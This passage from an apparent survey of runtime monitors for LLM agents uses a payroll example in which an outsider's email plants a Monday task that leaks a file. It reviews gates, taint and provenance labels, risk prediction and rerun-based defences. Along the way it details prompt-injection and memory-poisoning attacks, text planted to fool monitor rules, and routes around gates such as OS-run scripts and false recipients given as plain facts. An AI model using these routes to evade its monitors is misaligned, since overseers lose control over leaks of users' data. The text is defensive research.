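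The monitor could inspect the script when the agent saves it. This works if the script contains the address, but *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) proves a limit on such inspections. Its example is a mail skill with code that sends whatever text the model supplies and written instructions that tell the model what to put in the message. Two versions of the skill have the same code and interface, but the instructions in one use a fixed template and those in the other have the model copy in a password.

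Their theorem applies when an inspection can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one and an attacker can trigger the leak. A sound gate then has to keep checking both versions when they run. The theorem doesn't cover inspections that can tell the versions apart. A payroll script with a fixed recipient would be easy to assess, but one that downloads the recipient's address on Monday would not.

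PACE therefore checks each tool call just before it runs, when the actual arguments are available. But it cannot observe what happens inside a tool, and a script that the operating system starts never reaches this check. To catch such a script, the developer would need another point where actions are logged, such as a mail server that accepts messages only from the monitored email tool. Otherwise the monitor's last chance to act is when the script is saved.

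### What recorded runs leave out

Approvals were almost absent from the attack collections in the replay study. Kekatos and colleagues also checked for the other information that rules about history need, and found that none of the three collections has real timestamps, a structured record of the state before and after each action, or a label for actions that cannot be undone. The recipient of a message or payment is identifiable in 58.4% of STAC chains, 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 5.8% of R-Judge records.

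For comparison, they examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC chains. This permission always came in reply to an agent message with no tool call, so it answered a proposal and was not part of the original request.

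About 89% of the τ-bench runs contain a change, so permission came before the change in roughly 59% of the runs where the policy required it. In the rest, either the agent broke the policy or the text search missed the user's permission. None of the 26 tools in τ-bench is an approval tool, so a monitor that recognised approvals by tool name would find none.

The contrast arises mainly because users send an average of seven messages per run in τ-bench and only an opening message in AgentDojo, so any approval field added there would be empty. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

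### A twelve-field event record

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. The table shows how they might look for event 4 of the harmful trace.

| Field | Possible value at event 4 |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Thursday, 10:15 |
| `actor` | the agent |
| `tool` | the file-writing tool |
| `action` | save a standing task |
| `object` | the task file |
| `recipient` | *r* |
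| `source` | the outsider's email at event 3 |
| `approval_id` | none |
| `session_id` | session 1 |
| `state_before` | no payroll task |
| `state_after` | a payroll task for every Monday |
| `trust_domain` | outsider |

In the harmless twin, the source field would be the user's message at event 1, and the trust domain field would be the user. Those two fields would be enough to distinguish the traces at event 4.

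According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software running the agent has all twelve values available whenever the agent calls a tool. This seems optimistic for `source`, because the software can read the address in the call but can't directly observe which text led the model to write it. It could search earlier events for the same address. This method works for exact values, including account numbers, but not for paraphrased instructions, because the wording no longer matches.

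### Trusting only answers to the agent's own lookups

Attackers can also target the record, because some of its contents come from them. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding text that an outsider could have written to runs that their payee and recipient rules had flagged. The rules then accepted the attacker's address as familiar in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. They had counted text in a certain format as evidence without checking its source, an error that involved no language model.

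Accepting evidence only from tool results would not fix this, because injected text usually arrives in a tool result. The office rule already had that restriction. The repair adds a second requirement, that the result must answer a lookup the agent itself made. In a form that looks only backward, the new condition is:

```
known_payee(p) = for some lookup t:
  once (result(t, p) and previous lookup(t))
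```

Here "previous" means the immediately preceding event. If the agent looks up past transactions with the bank and the response lists payee *p*, then *p* becomes a known payee. Planted text is not a response to a lookup, so it adds no payees to the list. An agent that makes several calls at once may receive the responses out of order, so in practice the software would have to match each response to its call by an identifier.

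With the repair in place, the same planted text changed none of the 606 flagged verdicts. The repaired rules caught the same number of the original attacks as before and fired on the same number of harmless runs. An ordinary benchmark therefore doesn't show the improvement, because the two versions differ only when someone attacks the monitor's evidence.

Kekatos and colleagues note that the repair fails if the attacker can forge a matching lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. They also note that they tested it only against one family of planted text, in recorded runs.

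The repair establishes which tool supplied the text but not who wrote it. In the payroll example, the agent makes a genuine lookup when it opens the inbox at event 2, and the mail tool's genuine answer contains the outsider's email. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and treats a trusted tool's output as untrusted if the tool read outside data. For the payroll rule, a lookup should count only if it queries a source outsiders can't write to, such as the company's staff directory.

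Kekatos and colleagues propose three more conditions, which they couldn't test because the recordings lack the necessary fields:

- A trusted contact must have existed before the current session.
- An approval must name the exact payee and amount.
- A new payee always needs explicit confirmation.

The first condition offers little protection against deferred harm, because a contact that an attacker planted in session 1 already exists when session 3 begins. The monitor would have to compare when the contact was created with when the agent saved the task, or require the contact to be older than any untrusted text that mentions it.

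### Labels on memory entries

Information about the source can also disappear without an attack on the monitor. Many agents store summaries of their sessions, and a summary may record an outsider's request as, for example, "the user sends the payroll file to *r* on Mondays". Xu, Xiao and colleagues call this provenance laundering. In their tests on cases derived from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the summaries described outside text as the user's own history or as an established procedure.

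Laundering was common even when few attacks succeeded. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories, 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action, but 99.0% of the memories had lost their true source. A low attack success rate in a short test therefore doesn't show that the stored memories are safe.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the source in a label the memory-writing model can't change. The labels run from unknown and external sources at the bottom, through tools and the user's history, to the user's explicit confirmation and the system itself at the top. Each claim in a summary gets the lowest label among the sources that support it, however the summary is worded. Payments, messages and deletions require the user's confirmation, and the words "user-confirmed" in a memory don't count as confirmation.

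With correct labels, none of the unauthorised high-risk actions in the tests got through. That follows almost directly from the design, since the labels decide what the agent may do, so the tests with damaged labels are more informative. When 20% of the source labels were missing, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the legitimate actions, so the main effect was lost time for the user. When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

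### A rule for tainted sessions

A simpler method labels whole sessions. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested it on a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. Their policy has four parts:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads from a source that outsiders can write to, such as the inbox, or retrieves a tainted memory entry.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
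3. Every memory entry permanently takes the label that the session has when the agent writes it.
4. The agent cannot send anything from a tainted session.

As a past-time rule, for sessions that run one after another, the policy is:

```
tainted   = (not session_start) since
              (reads_outside or loads_tainted)

violation = send and tainted
```

`reads_outside` is true when the agent uses a tool that returns text written by outsiders, and `loads_tainted` is true when the agent retrieves an entry labeled as tainted. Whenever the agent writes an entry, the software labels it with the current value of `tainted`.

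The stored label avoids a recursive definition of taint, which standard MFOTL cannot express for chains of copied files. Whether an entry is tainted can depend on an earlier entry, but the software saves the result with the entry, so the rule can read it in a later session as an ordinary fact.

Das and colleagues prove that an attack planted in one session cannot make the agent send something in another. The agent must read the outsider's text before it writes the harmful entry, so the session is already tainted and the entry is labeled tainted. The entry can affect a later session only if the agent retrieves it, which taints that session too, and the policy then blocks the agent from sending. The same reasoning extends to longer chains, since any session that retrieves a tainted entry writes only tainted entries afterwards. In the experiments, no attack succeeded under this policy with either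 of the two models tested.

The proof assumes that the software applies every label completely. It doesn't cover tainted content that reaches an entry without a tainted label, or information hidden in the arguments of tool calls. In the payroll example, the software would have to label the task file as well as the memory file. Otherwise `loads_tainted` would be false at event 10, and the leak at event 12 would go through.

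If the task file is labelled, the policy blocks the leak, but it also blocks the twin. In both traces the agent opens the inbox at event 2 and saves the task at event 4, so both tasks are labelled tainted. A monitor that receives only these labels therefore fails Ferrando's test for the payroll question.

Das and colleagues measured how this affects success on seven kinds of legitimate task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory system that retrieves past conversations, average success fell from 99% to 71%. It fell to zero on two kinds, which involve opening the inbox and then sending a reply. The linked rule would allow many of those replies because it tracks individual addresses, but it would miss a planted instruction that names no address, which the session label would catch.

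### Signed lineage

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which earlier entries influenced each new one, an approach between labelling a whole session and following a single address. The writer of each entry signs it, and the software adds it to a log in which any later change would be detectable.

Signatures alone don't stop a deferred attack. If the agent summarizes an outsider's document, the summary carries the agent's valid signature. The system therefore also weights each link between entries from 0 to 1 to estimate how much the older entry influenced the newer one. A new entry takes the worst trust label among the older entries whose links to it exceed a chosen threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any chain of summaries if every link exceeds the threshold.

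That condition can fail in a long chain. In one scripted test, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous link's weight, so the fourth is about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four rounds of summarising and disappears in the fifth. By default, the system treats an entry with no link above the threshold as fully trusted. Developers can reverse this default, but more legitimate entries would then count as untrusted.

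In return, the weights could distinguish the payroll task from its twin. A good estimate would trace the harmful task to the email and the harmless one to the user's request, even though the agent had opened the inbox in both cases. The guarantee then depends on that estimate, which one version of the system gets from a second language model. That model has to read the attacker's text to judge its influence. The developers wrapped the text as data to make the model harder to manipulate, but they acknowledge that an attacker who got every weight below the threshold would defeat the check.

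The log also protects an entry only after the software has written it, so an entry with a wrong source label can still carry a valid signature. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish how a record was produced from how well it is protected against later changes. They found few systems that reported tamper-evident records, and no benchmark in their catalogue that tested the whole chain from source to action. They gathered the works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some.

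### Agents that run in parallel

The discussion so far has assumed one trace with a single order of events. When several agents work at once, one may act before it can know what another has done. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a code review team in which one agent runs tests, another scans for security problems and a third decides whether to merge the change. The testing agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a second message. The third agent merges the change before that message arrives.

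In a central log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so the merge looks like a violation even though the merging agent had received only the pass. Bollig's logic evaluates a rule using only the agent's own events and those it could know about through a chain of messages.

The logic adds an operator, written `@A`, that moves to the latest event of agent A that the current agent can know about. Suppose a chat agent talks to the user and a separate mail agent sends the payroll file. For one fixed address, a rule for the mail agent could be:

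```
send and not @Chat((not withdrawn) since confirmed)
```

The "since" part follows the chat agent's own history. The mail agent breaks the rule if it sends the file when, as far as it can know, the user has not confirmed the address or has withdrawn the confirmation. When Bollig had a coding agent write a similar rule, the agent put "since" outside the operator in one of three runs, so the rule followed the wrong agent's history. The coding agent's own tests revealed the mistake.

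To evaluate such rules, each agent's monitor keeps a vector clock, a list of how many events it knows about from each agent. Each message carries the sender's clock and the latest values of the relevant formulas. The receiving monitor compares the clocks and copies any information newer than its own. Bollig proved that the value each monitor computes matches the formal meaning of the rule, and checked the proof in Lean. For the code-review rule with four participants, monitoring took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with 32 participants, the added data reached 17 kilobytes.

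Harm can still occur when a verdict of this kind is correct. If the user withdraws the confirmation but the chat agent's message hasn't arrived, the mail agent sends the file without breaking the rule. A developer could reduce this risk by making the mail agent ask the chat agent for the current status and wait for the answer before sending anything confidential. This would delay each of those emails, and a withdrawal just after the answer would still come too late.

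Persistent state creates another gap, because Bollig's monitors pass their information along with messages. If a planning agent saves the payroll task to a file and the mail agent reads that file four days later, no message passes between them. The software would have to store the planning agent's clock and formula values with the file and treat the later reading as the receipt of a message. Otherwise, the mail agent's monitor would have a record of the task but no information about the email that led to it.

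## Can a monitor predict or block the later act?

A monitor can recognise the payroll leak at event 12 if it has a good record of where *r* came from. To prevent the leak, it must also be able to stop the email or warn someone early enough for them to remove the task.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider studied monitors that can only halt a program just before a step that would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. For any other rule, some violation never shows in a finite trace, so the monitor has no point at which to halt the program. The linked payroll rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before event 12.

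Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later analysed monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the rule that the agent eventually reports every task it saves, but a monitor that can insert actions can enforce it by messaging the user after each save.

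ContrAgent, the contract-based monitor from Xiao and colleagues, has a weaker version of this ability. When a rule requires a particular tool call as the agent's next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make that call and rejects anything else. But the agent still has to make the call, so the obligation remains unmet if the session ends first.

A monitor can observe some events that it cannot control. The basic example is the passing of time. If the agent must report a saved task within 24 hours, a monitor cannot keep the deadline from passing. David Basin and colleagues extended Schneider's theory to such events in 2013.

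AgenticRV, Ferrando's monitoring software, separates events it can hold (calls to tools that the developer has wrapped) from events it can only observe (model replies and completed calls). In the payroll example, a gate could hold the agent's email at event 12 but couldn't stop the outsider from writing to the user. A gate that can withhold tool results, as ContrAgent can, could also hide the outsider's email from the agent. But Xiao and colleagues point out that withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool has already done. For example, hiding the confirmation that the payroll email was sent wouldn't unsend the file.

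### Conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it.
2. The software checks and carries out effects one at a time, so that each check uses the true history of completed effects.
3. The gate rejects every effect that would break the rule.
4. A rejection stops the effect, and so does a failure of the monitor.

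The proof is by induction. At the start there are no effects, so the history complies with the rule. If the gate blocks an effect, the history stays the same. If the gate releases an effect, the new history complies because the gate would otherwise have blocked the effect.

The proof is simple, and the conditions are most useful as a checklist. A script that the operating system runs on its own bypasses the gate. Two agents running in parallel can exceed a limit of one payroll email a week if they propose emails at the same moment and the gate checks both before either is sent. If *r* is missing a label, the gate releases an email it should reject. And if the software lets calls through whenever the monitor takes too long to respond, an overloaded monitor won't block them.

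Ferrando tested a gate on 34 scripted tool calls, six of them unsafe. On its own, a temporal monitor for approvals missed two unsafe calls, and a monitor for the content and destination of reports missed two others. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe calls. The test shows that different monitors can work together in one gate, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in practice, because no language model chose the actions.

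### Blocked attempts and completed effects

Once a gate can block calls, the trace contains attempts that had no effect, and the monitor must not treat them as completed actions. Suppose the gate blocks the payroll email and the user then confirms *r*. If the monitor's rule forbids attempting an unapproved send, the blocked attempt has permanently violated it. A gate that blocks every call while the verdict is "violated" would then refuse the email even though the user has approved it.

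Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and contrasts it with a recoverable gate, which checks only whether the current call is allowed given the relevant history. A second monitor can keep a record of the failed attempt for later investigation.

After blocking a call, ContrAgent removes only that call from the monitored trace and reverses any changes it made to the counters. Otherwise, with a limit of one payroll email a week, a blocked attempt would use up the allowance and the accountant's real report couldn't go out. Resetting the whole monitor after each block would be dangerous because it would empty both Untrusted and Pending, so the agent could send the payroll file on its second try.

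### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system from Kamath and colleagues, begins checking before the model has finished writing the call. The developer writes rules in a small language with terms such as "before" and "after", and the system translates them into first-order logic. As the model generates a tool call, Agent-C works in a loop:

1. It reads the partial text as a proposed call.
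2. It looks up any facts the rule needs, such as who owns an order.
3. A solver determines whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If so, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate something else, with a penalty on the rejected text.
5. It repeats this until the model produces a compliant call or the retries run out.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to a single function name or argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of every possible next token, so Agent-C has to regenerate whole calls with their models.

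Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. With open-weight models, agents without a safeguard complied with the policies 37.8% of the time on average. Compliance rose to 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to check the agent's output; to 82.3% with AgentSpec, which uses hand-written rules; and to 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C also raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

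Agent-C's 100% result follows from its design, because it releases only calls that satisfy the formula. The result doesn't show that the formula matches the written policy, and two of the formulas described earlier don't quite match it.

The effect on task success is more informative, because a gate could achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. Claude's success rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. In their conference abstract, Kamath and colleagues report lower rates, 66.1% and 69.3%, but a similar gain. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counts a task as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, but the gate evidently didn't stop the agents from doing their work.

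### ContrAgent on operating procedures

ContrAgent checks each finished call before the tool runs. When it blocks one, it sends the agent a message identifying the rule that applies and, where possible, the step to take first, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on live agents with SOPBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it left undone.

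| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent's advantage was greatest on complicated procedures. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them and none of the forbidden ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a gate can't make a weak agent more capable.

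Some of the remaining failures came from how the agent responded to a block. In healthcare, success dropped from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation, though it could have.

The 98% figure may not hold for other sets of runs. When Xiao and colleagues replayed stored SOPBench runs, the same rules caught only 54.7% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test.

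### What the procedural tests show about deferred harm

The rules in these tests, like the triggering rule in the payroll example, require one event to come before another. The results are therefore good evidence that a gate can enforce such a rule on a live agent without stopping its legitimate work. The rule applies regardless of the time between the two events, provided the record lasts.

But each test takes place within one conversation, so the monitor starts with everything it needs. The violations happen because the agent skips a required step, sometimes at a dishonest user's request, not because of text an outsider planted earlier. Neither benchmark tests whether a monitor can keep a record of where an address came from between sessions.

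Recovering from a block would also be harder in the payroll case. A customer-service agent can usually perform the missing check itself, but the payroll agent needs the user's confirmation, and the user may not be there on Monday morning. The agent then has to wait, and the software has to prevent it from looking for another way to send the file.

### Estimating the chance of harm

A gate acts only when the agent proposes the harmful call. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a way to act sooner by estimating how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later. In its motivating example, a household robot turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen for another task. Neither action is unsafe by itself, but the risk grows while nobody watches the stove.

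To set up ProbGuard, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts to track, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs, and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

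A small invented example shows the calculation for a payroll task. Suppose the agent has saved a task with an unconfirmed address, and recorded runs contain 100 steps from that state. In 90 of them the task was still waiting at the next step, in 6 the user had confirmed or deleted it, which ended the matter, and in 4 the agent had leaked the file. Let *x* be the probability of an eventual leak while the task is waiting. Either the leak happens at the next step, or the task is still waiting and the probability is *x* again:

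```
x = 0.04 + 0.90x
x = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4
```

The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.6. ProbGuard would raise an alarm at event 4, when the agent saves the task, if the threshold were 0.7 but not if it were 0.5.

A longer wait doesn't change this result. If the task stayed in place in 9,990 of 10,000 steps, with 6 confirmations or deletions and 4 leaks, *x* would still be 0.4. But a monitor that looked only ten steps ahead would estimate a risk of 26% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

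Looking ahead without a limit causes a different problem for an agent that runs for years. If confirmed tasks lead back to ordinary work and new malicious emails keep arriving, the probability of never leaking is zero from every state in the chain, so the alarm never stops. The developer therefore has to set a limit, and an attacker can schedule the task for a date beyond it.

Rare attacks also leave little data to learn from. ProbGuard can add one imaginary observation to every possible transition so that it doesn't treat an unseen event as impossible. If an unconfirmed task appeared at 30 recorded steps, none followed by a leak, and a leak was one of three possible next states, the estimated chance of a leak after each such step would be 1 in 33. The estimate would be above zero only because of the imaginary observation.

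### ProbGuard's results

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
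| Halt the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most useful work. Warning the model gave a better balance, but it works only if the model follows the warning. A model that has accepted a planted instruction might ignore it, since Xu and colleagues found that text warnings had little effect once the instruction was in the task file.

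The second test used Apollo, self-driving software that doesn't rely on a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in six types of safe drive, and its average warning came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, the longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario. Because the warnings came only seconds ahead, the test provides little evidence about predicting violations days ahead.

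Wang and Wei learned each model from only 30 runs. By their own analysis, they needed at least 185 runs to guarantee the accuracy of the driving estimates and at least 530 for the household ones.

They also warn that a chain can miss delayed effects if its states leave out relevant history. In the payroll example, if each state described only the current session, the chain would give the harmful trace and its twin the same probability. To tell them apart, the state would have to record whether an unconfirmed address is in Pending. The temporal monitor already stores that fact, so the chain would mainly help rank the waiting tasks by risk.

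A change in behaviour is a more serious problem, because ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use. Planting rates in CarryoverBench varied so much between models that a chain learned from one could give poor estimates for another. A routine model upgrade could therefore make an accurate chain unreliable.

### Sampling possible continuations

A monitor can also estimate risk by having the model continue several times from the current history and counting how many continuations violate the rule. Alamdari and colleagues combine sampling-based prediction with a component that can change the agent's input or replace its output when the risk is high. They report that this significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance, though they didn't test it on agents under attack.

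Sampling uses the current model, so it works better after an upgrade than a chain learned from old runs. Long delays are harder to handle because the monitor has to invent the events in between. To continue from event 4 to event 12, it would have to invent the user's request to move a meeting, the calendar's response and the scheduler's message three days later, and small differences in these could change what the agent does.

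Detecting rare outcomes also requires many samples. If 5% of continuations lead to a leak, 20 samples will include no leaks 36% of the time. The monitor needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of observing at least one.

A developer could avoid most of the wait for a scheduled task by rehearsing it as soon as the agent saves it. The software would open a copy of session 3 with simulated tools and let the agent carry out the task there. This would probably reveal the payroll email days in advance, since most planted tasks in CarryoverBench triggered in the first round. The agent would also send the email in a rehearsal of the harmless twin, so the monitor would still need the source of *r* to determine whether to flag it. An attacker could defeat the rehearsal with a task that doesn't download the recipient's address until Monday.

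### Rerunning a step without the suspect text

A monitor can test what caused the agent to propose its next step, rather than simulate the future. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to stop prompt injections, reruns the model without the suspect text and compares the actions the model proposes in each run.

AgentSentry works after each tool result arrives and before the agent acts on it. It saves a snapshot and runs the model in up to four ways, without carrying out any of the proposed calls:

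| | Tool result as received | Suspect text removed |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | What the agent proposes now | Whether it would still propose it |
| **Fixed test prompt** | Which action the text is trying to cause | Whether that action disappears |

The test prompt has the model check whether the tool result contains an attempt to control the agent and quote the relevant passage. AgentSentry removes that passage for the reruns in the right-hand column. If the agent no longer makes its proposal under the user's own request, and the action from the test prompt also disappears, AgentSentry attributes the proposal to the attacker and lets the agent continue from the cleaned text.

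This test would work well at the planting step of the payroll example. The user asked only for a summary of the inbox, so the agent would not save the task without the outsider's instruction. In the harmless version, the user asked for the task, so the agent would still propose saving it. Unlike the linked rule, this test provides evidence that the outsider's instruction caused the save.

AgentSentry also checks for gradual changes over the last three tool results, and it records harmful actions that the suspect text was meant to cause. If the agent later proposes exactly the same call, AgentSentry intervenes even when the rerun doesn't reveal the cause.

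This memory covers only the last three tool results. Between the outsider's email and the payroll email, the agent receives four results, from saving the task, updating the calendar, opening the task file and opening the payroll file, so the inbox record has expired by event 12. A longer memory might not help, because the action it stored at event 3 would probably be the save rather than the later email.

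A new test in session 3 would not distinguish the harmful trace from the twin either, because without the task file's entry, the agent would stop proposing the email in both.

### AgentSentry's results

With AgentSentry, none of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of three models, so the success rate is probably below 0.39% for each model. But Zhang and colleagues note that most AgentDojo attacks unfold over few steps. AgentSentry also intervened wrongly in 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks.

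They therefore built 96 longer attacks, which included delayed triggers, poisoned memory and instructions spread over several sources. Eleven succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 37 against the next-best defence that still let agents finish their tasks. AgentSentry's protection weakened as the gap between the injected text and its effect grew. It also intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless workflows.

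In half of these longer attacks, the agent sent an authorised email to the right person but included material it shouldn't have read. The check for gradual changes reduced the number of these attacks that succeeded from 43 of 48 to 7.

Zhang and colleagues also altered attacks to target AgentSentry's methods. Of the 19 altered attacks that worked on an undefended agent, 2 also succeeded against AgentSentry. In both, the attacker supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for AgentSentry to remove. An attacker could do the same in the payroll example by changing the accountant's address in a shared contact list.

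AgentSentry reruns the current model at each step, so its evidence stays current after a model upgrade. But it can't detect harmful actions that come from the model's weights or the agent's own plan, because those don't depend on outside text. It also raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds.

### Planting or triggering

A gate at the planting step and a gate at the triggering step can each stop cases that the other misses.

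| How the harm arises | Gate on saved tasks and files | Gate on emails |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email leads the agent to save a task. | Can stop the save | Can stop the email |
| The agent saves a script that sends the file by itself. | Can stop the save | Has no call to stop |
| The agent finds the instruction again in the original document. | Has no save to stop | Can stop the email |
| Training has taught the model to leak the file. | Has no save to stop | Can stop the email |

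At the planting step, when the agent saves the task, the source of the instruction is still in the conversation and the user is usually present to answer a question. If a gate at this step is wrong, the user loses little, because the task isn't due yet. But the save looks harmless, and the task's description may not reveal what the agent will send.

At the triggering step, the gate can check the actual file and recipient, so it can apply a precise rule. But the user may be away, and a wrong verdict either delays the accountant's report or releases a file that nobody can get back.

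Blocking only the email also leaves the task in place, and the agent will try again the next Monday. A fixed rule would block the email every time, but a check with random errors, such as a language model's judgement, might miss it. If the check had an independent 2% chance of missing the leak each week, the file would have a 65% chance of getting out within a year. After blocking the email, the software should therefore disable the task that led to it.

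The two gates can also work together through a monitor that suppresses an action and later inserts it. When the agent saves a task with an address from untrusted text, the software can store the task in a disabled state and ask the user about *r*. The software enables the task only if the user confirms, so an unanswered question delays a report but doesn't cause a leak. The gate on emails remains in place for harm that involves no saved task.

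## What has monitoring software, aircraft and vehicles taught?

Engineers have used runtime monitors on drones, robots and large computer systems for more than twenty years, and several projects have reported how their monitors performed and what went wrong. These reports show what a gate on the payroll agent would need, and which advantages those projects had that an agent's developer lacks.

### Measuring the distance from a violation

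Aircraft and vehicles produce numbers, such as height and speed, so a monitor can measure how close they are to breaking a rule. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 for rules about such signals. A basic statement in STL compares a signal with a fixed number, and the temporal operators have time limits. Later researchers added a numerical verdict, which they call robustness. It is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if the signal breaks it:

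```
margin(x ≥ c)         = x − c
margin(not A)         = −margin(A)
margin(A and B)       = the smaller of the two margins
margin(A or B)        = the larger of the two margins
margin(always A)      = the smallest margin of A in the time window
margin(eventually A)  = the largest margin of A in the time window
```

Suppose a drone must stay at or above 50 metres for ten seconds, and its lowest reading in that time is 55 metres. The margin is 5 metres, so reading errors of less than 5 metres could not change the verdict. A lowest reading of 47 metres would give a margin of −3 metres.

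Some rules for agents have a useful margin. An agent that has spent 480 euros of a 500-euro limit has 20 left. The payroll rule has no margin, because an address is either confirmed or not. An address that differs from the accountant's by one letter is no closer to being correct, and an attacker might choose it because it looks similar. At event 11, one step before the leak, the monitor therefore has no measure of how close the harm is.

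A monitor can also use physics to predict a violation before it happens. Copilot, a NASA language for writing monitors, can express the rule that two aircraft must stay well clear of each other. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) give a formula that triggers an alarm if the aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, or soon will be on their present courses. With a distance threshold of 100 metres and a time threshold of 35 seconds, two drones at the same height approaching head-on at a combined 20 metres per second would trigger the alarm when they are 700 metres apart.

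That prediction is reliable because an aircraft can't change its velocity instantly. No physical law limits an agent's next action in this way, so an agent that has opened the payroll file might send it, summarise it, or stop.

### A simple controller to fall back on

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller when the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one can be a program that nobody fully understands.

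The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Suppose a car's top speed is 20 metres per second and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At top speed, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is still 50 metres away.

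The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It waits until nearly the last moment when this manoeuvre would still work, so it rarely intervenes unnecessarily. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

For the payroll agent, the simple controller could be a fixed program that saves the email as a draft, disables the Monday task and messages the user. It would use no language model, so planted text could not influence it. But it has to take over before event 12, because it can't recover a file the agent has already sent. If the mail server held outgoing messages for an hour, the program could still cancel the email during that time.

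Halting the agent is not always safe. If the agent has shut down an old server and not yet started the new one, halting it leaves the company with neither running. Each kind of job therefore needs its own fallback, and a personal assistant needs many because it does many kinds of jobs.

Even a safe halt can disrupt work. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, had a safety check that froze it when a joint seemed to be under too much force. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* that a faulty position sensor could also make the force appear too high. The robot then stopped in the middle of a task until ground control worked out the cause.

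### A plausible rule and the first real trace

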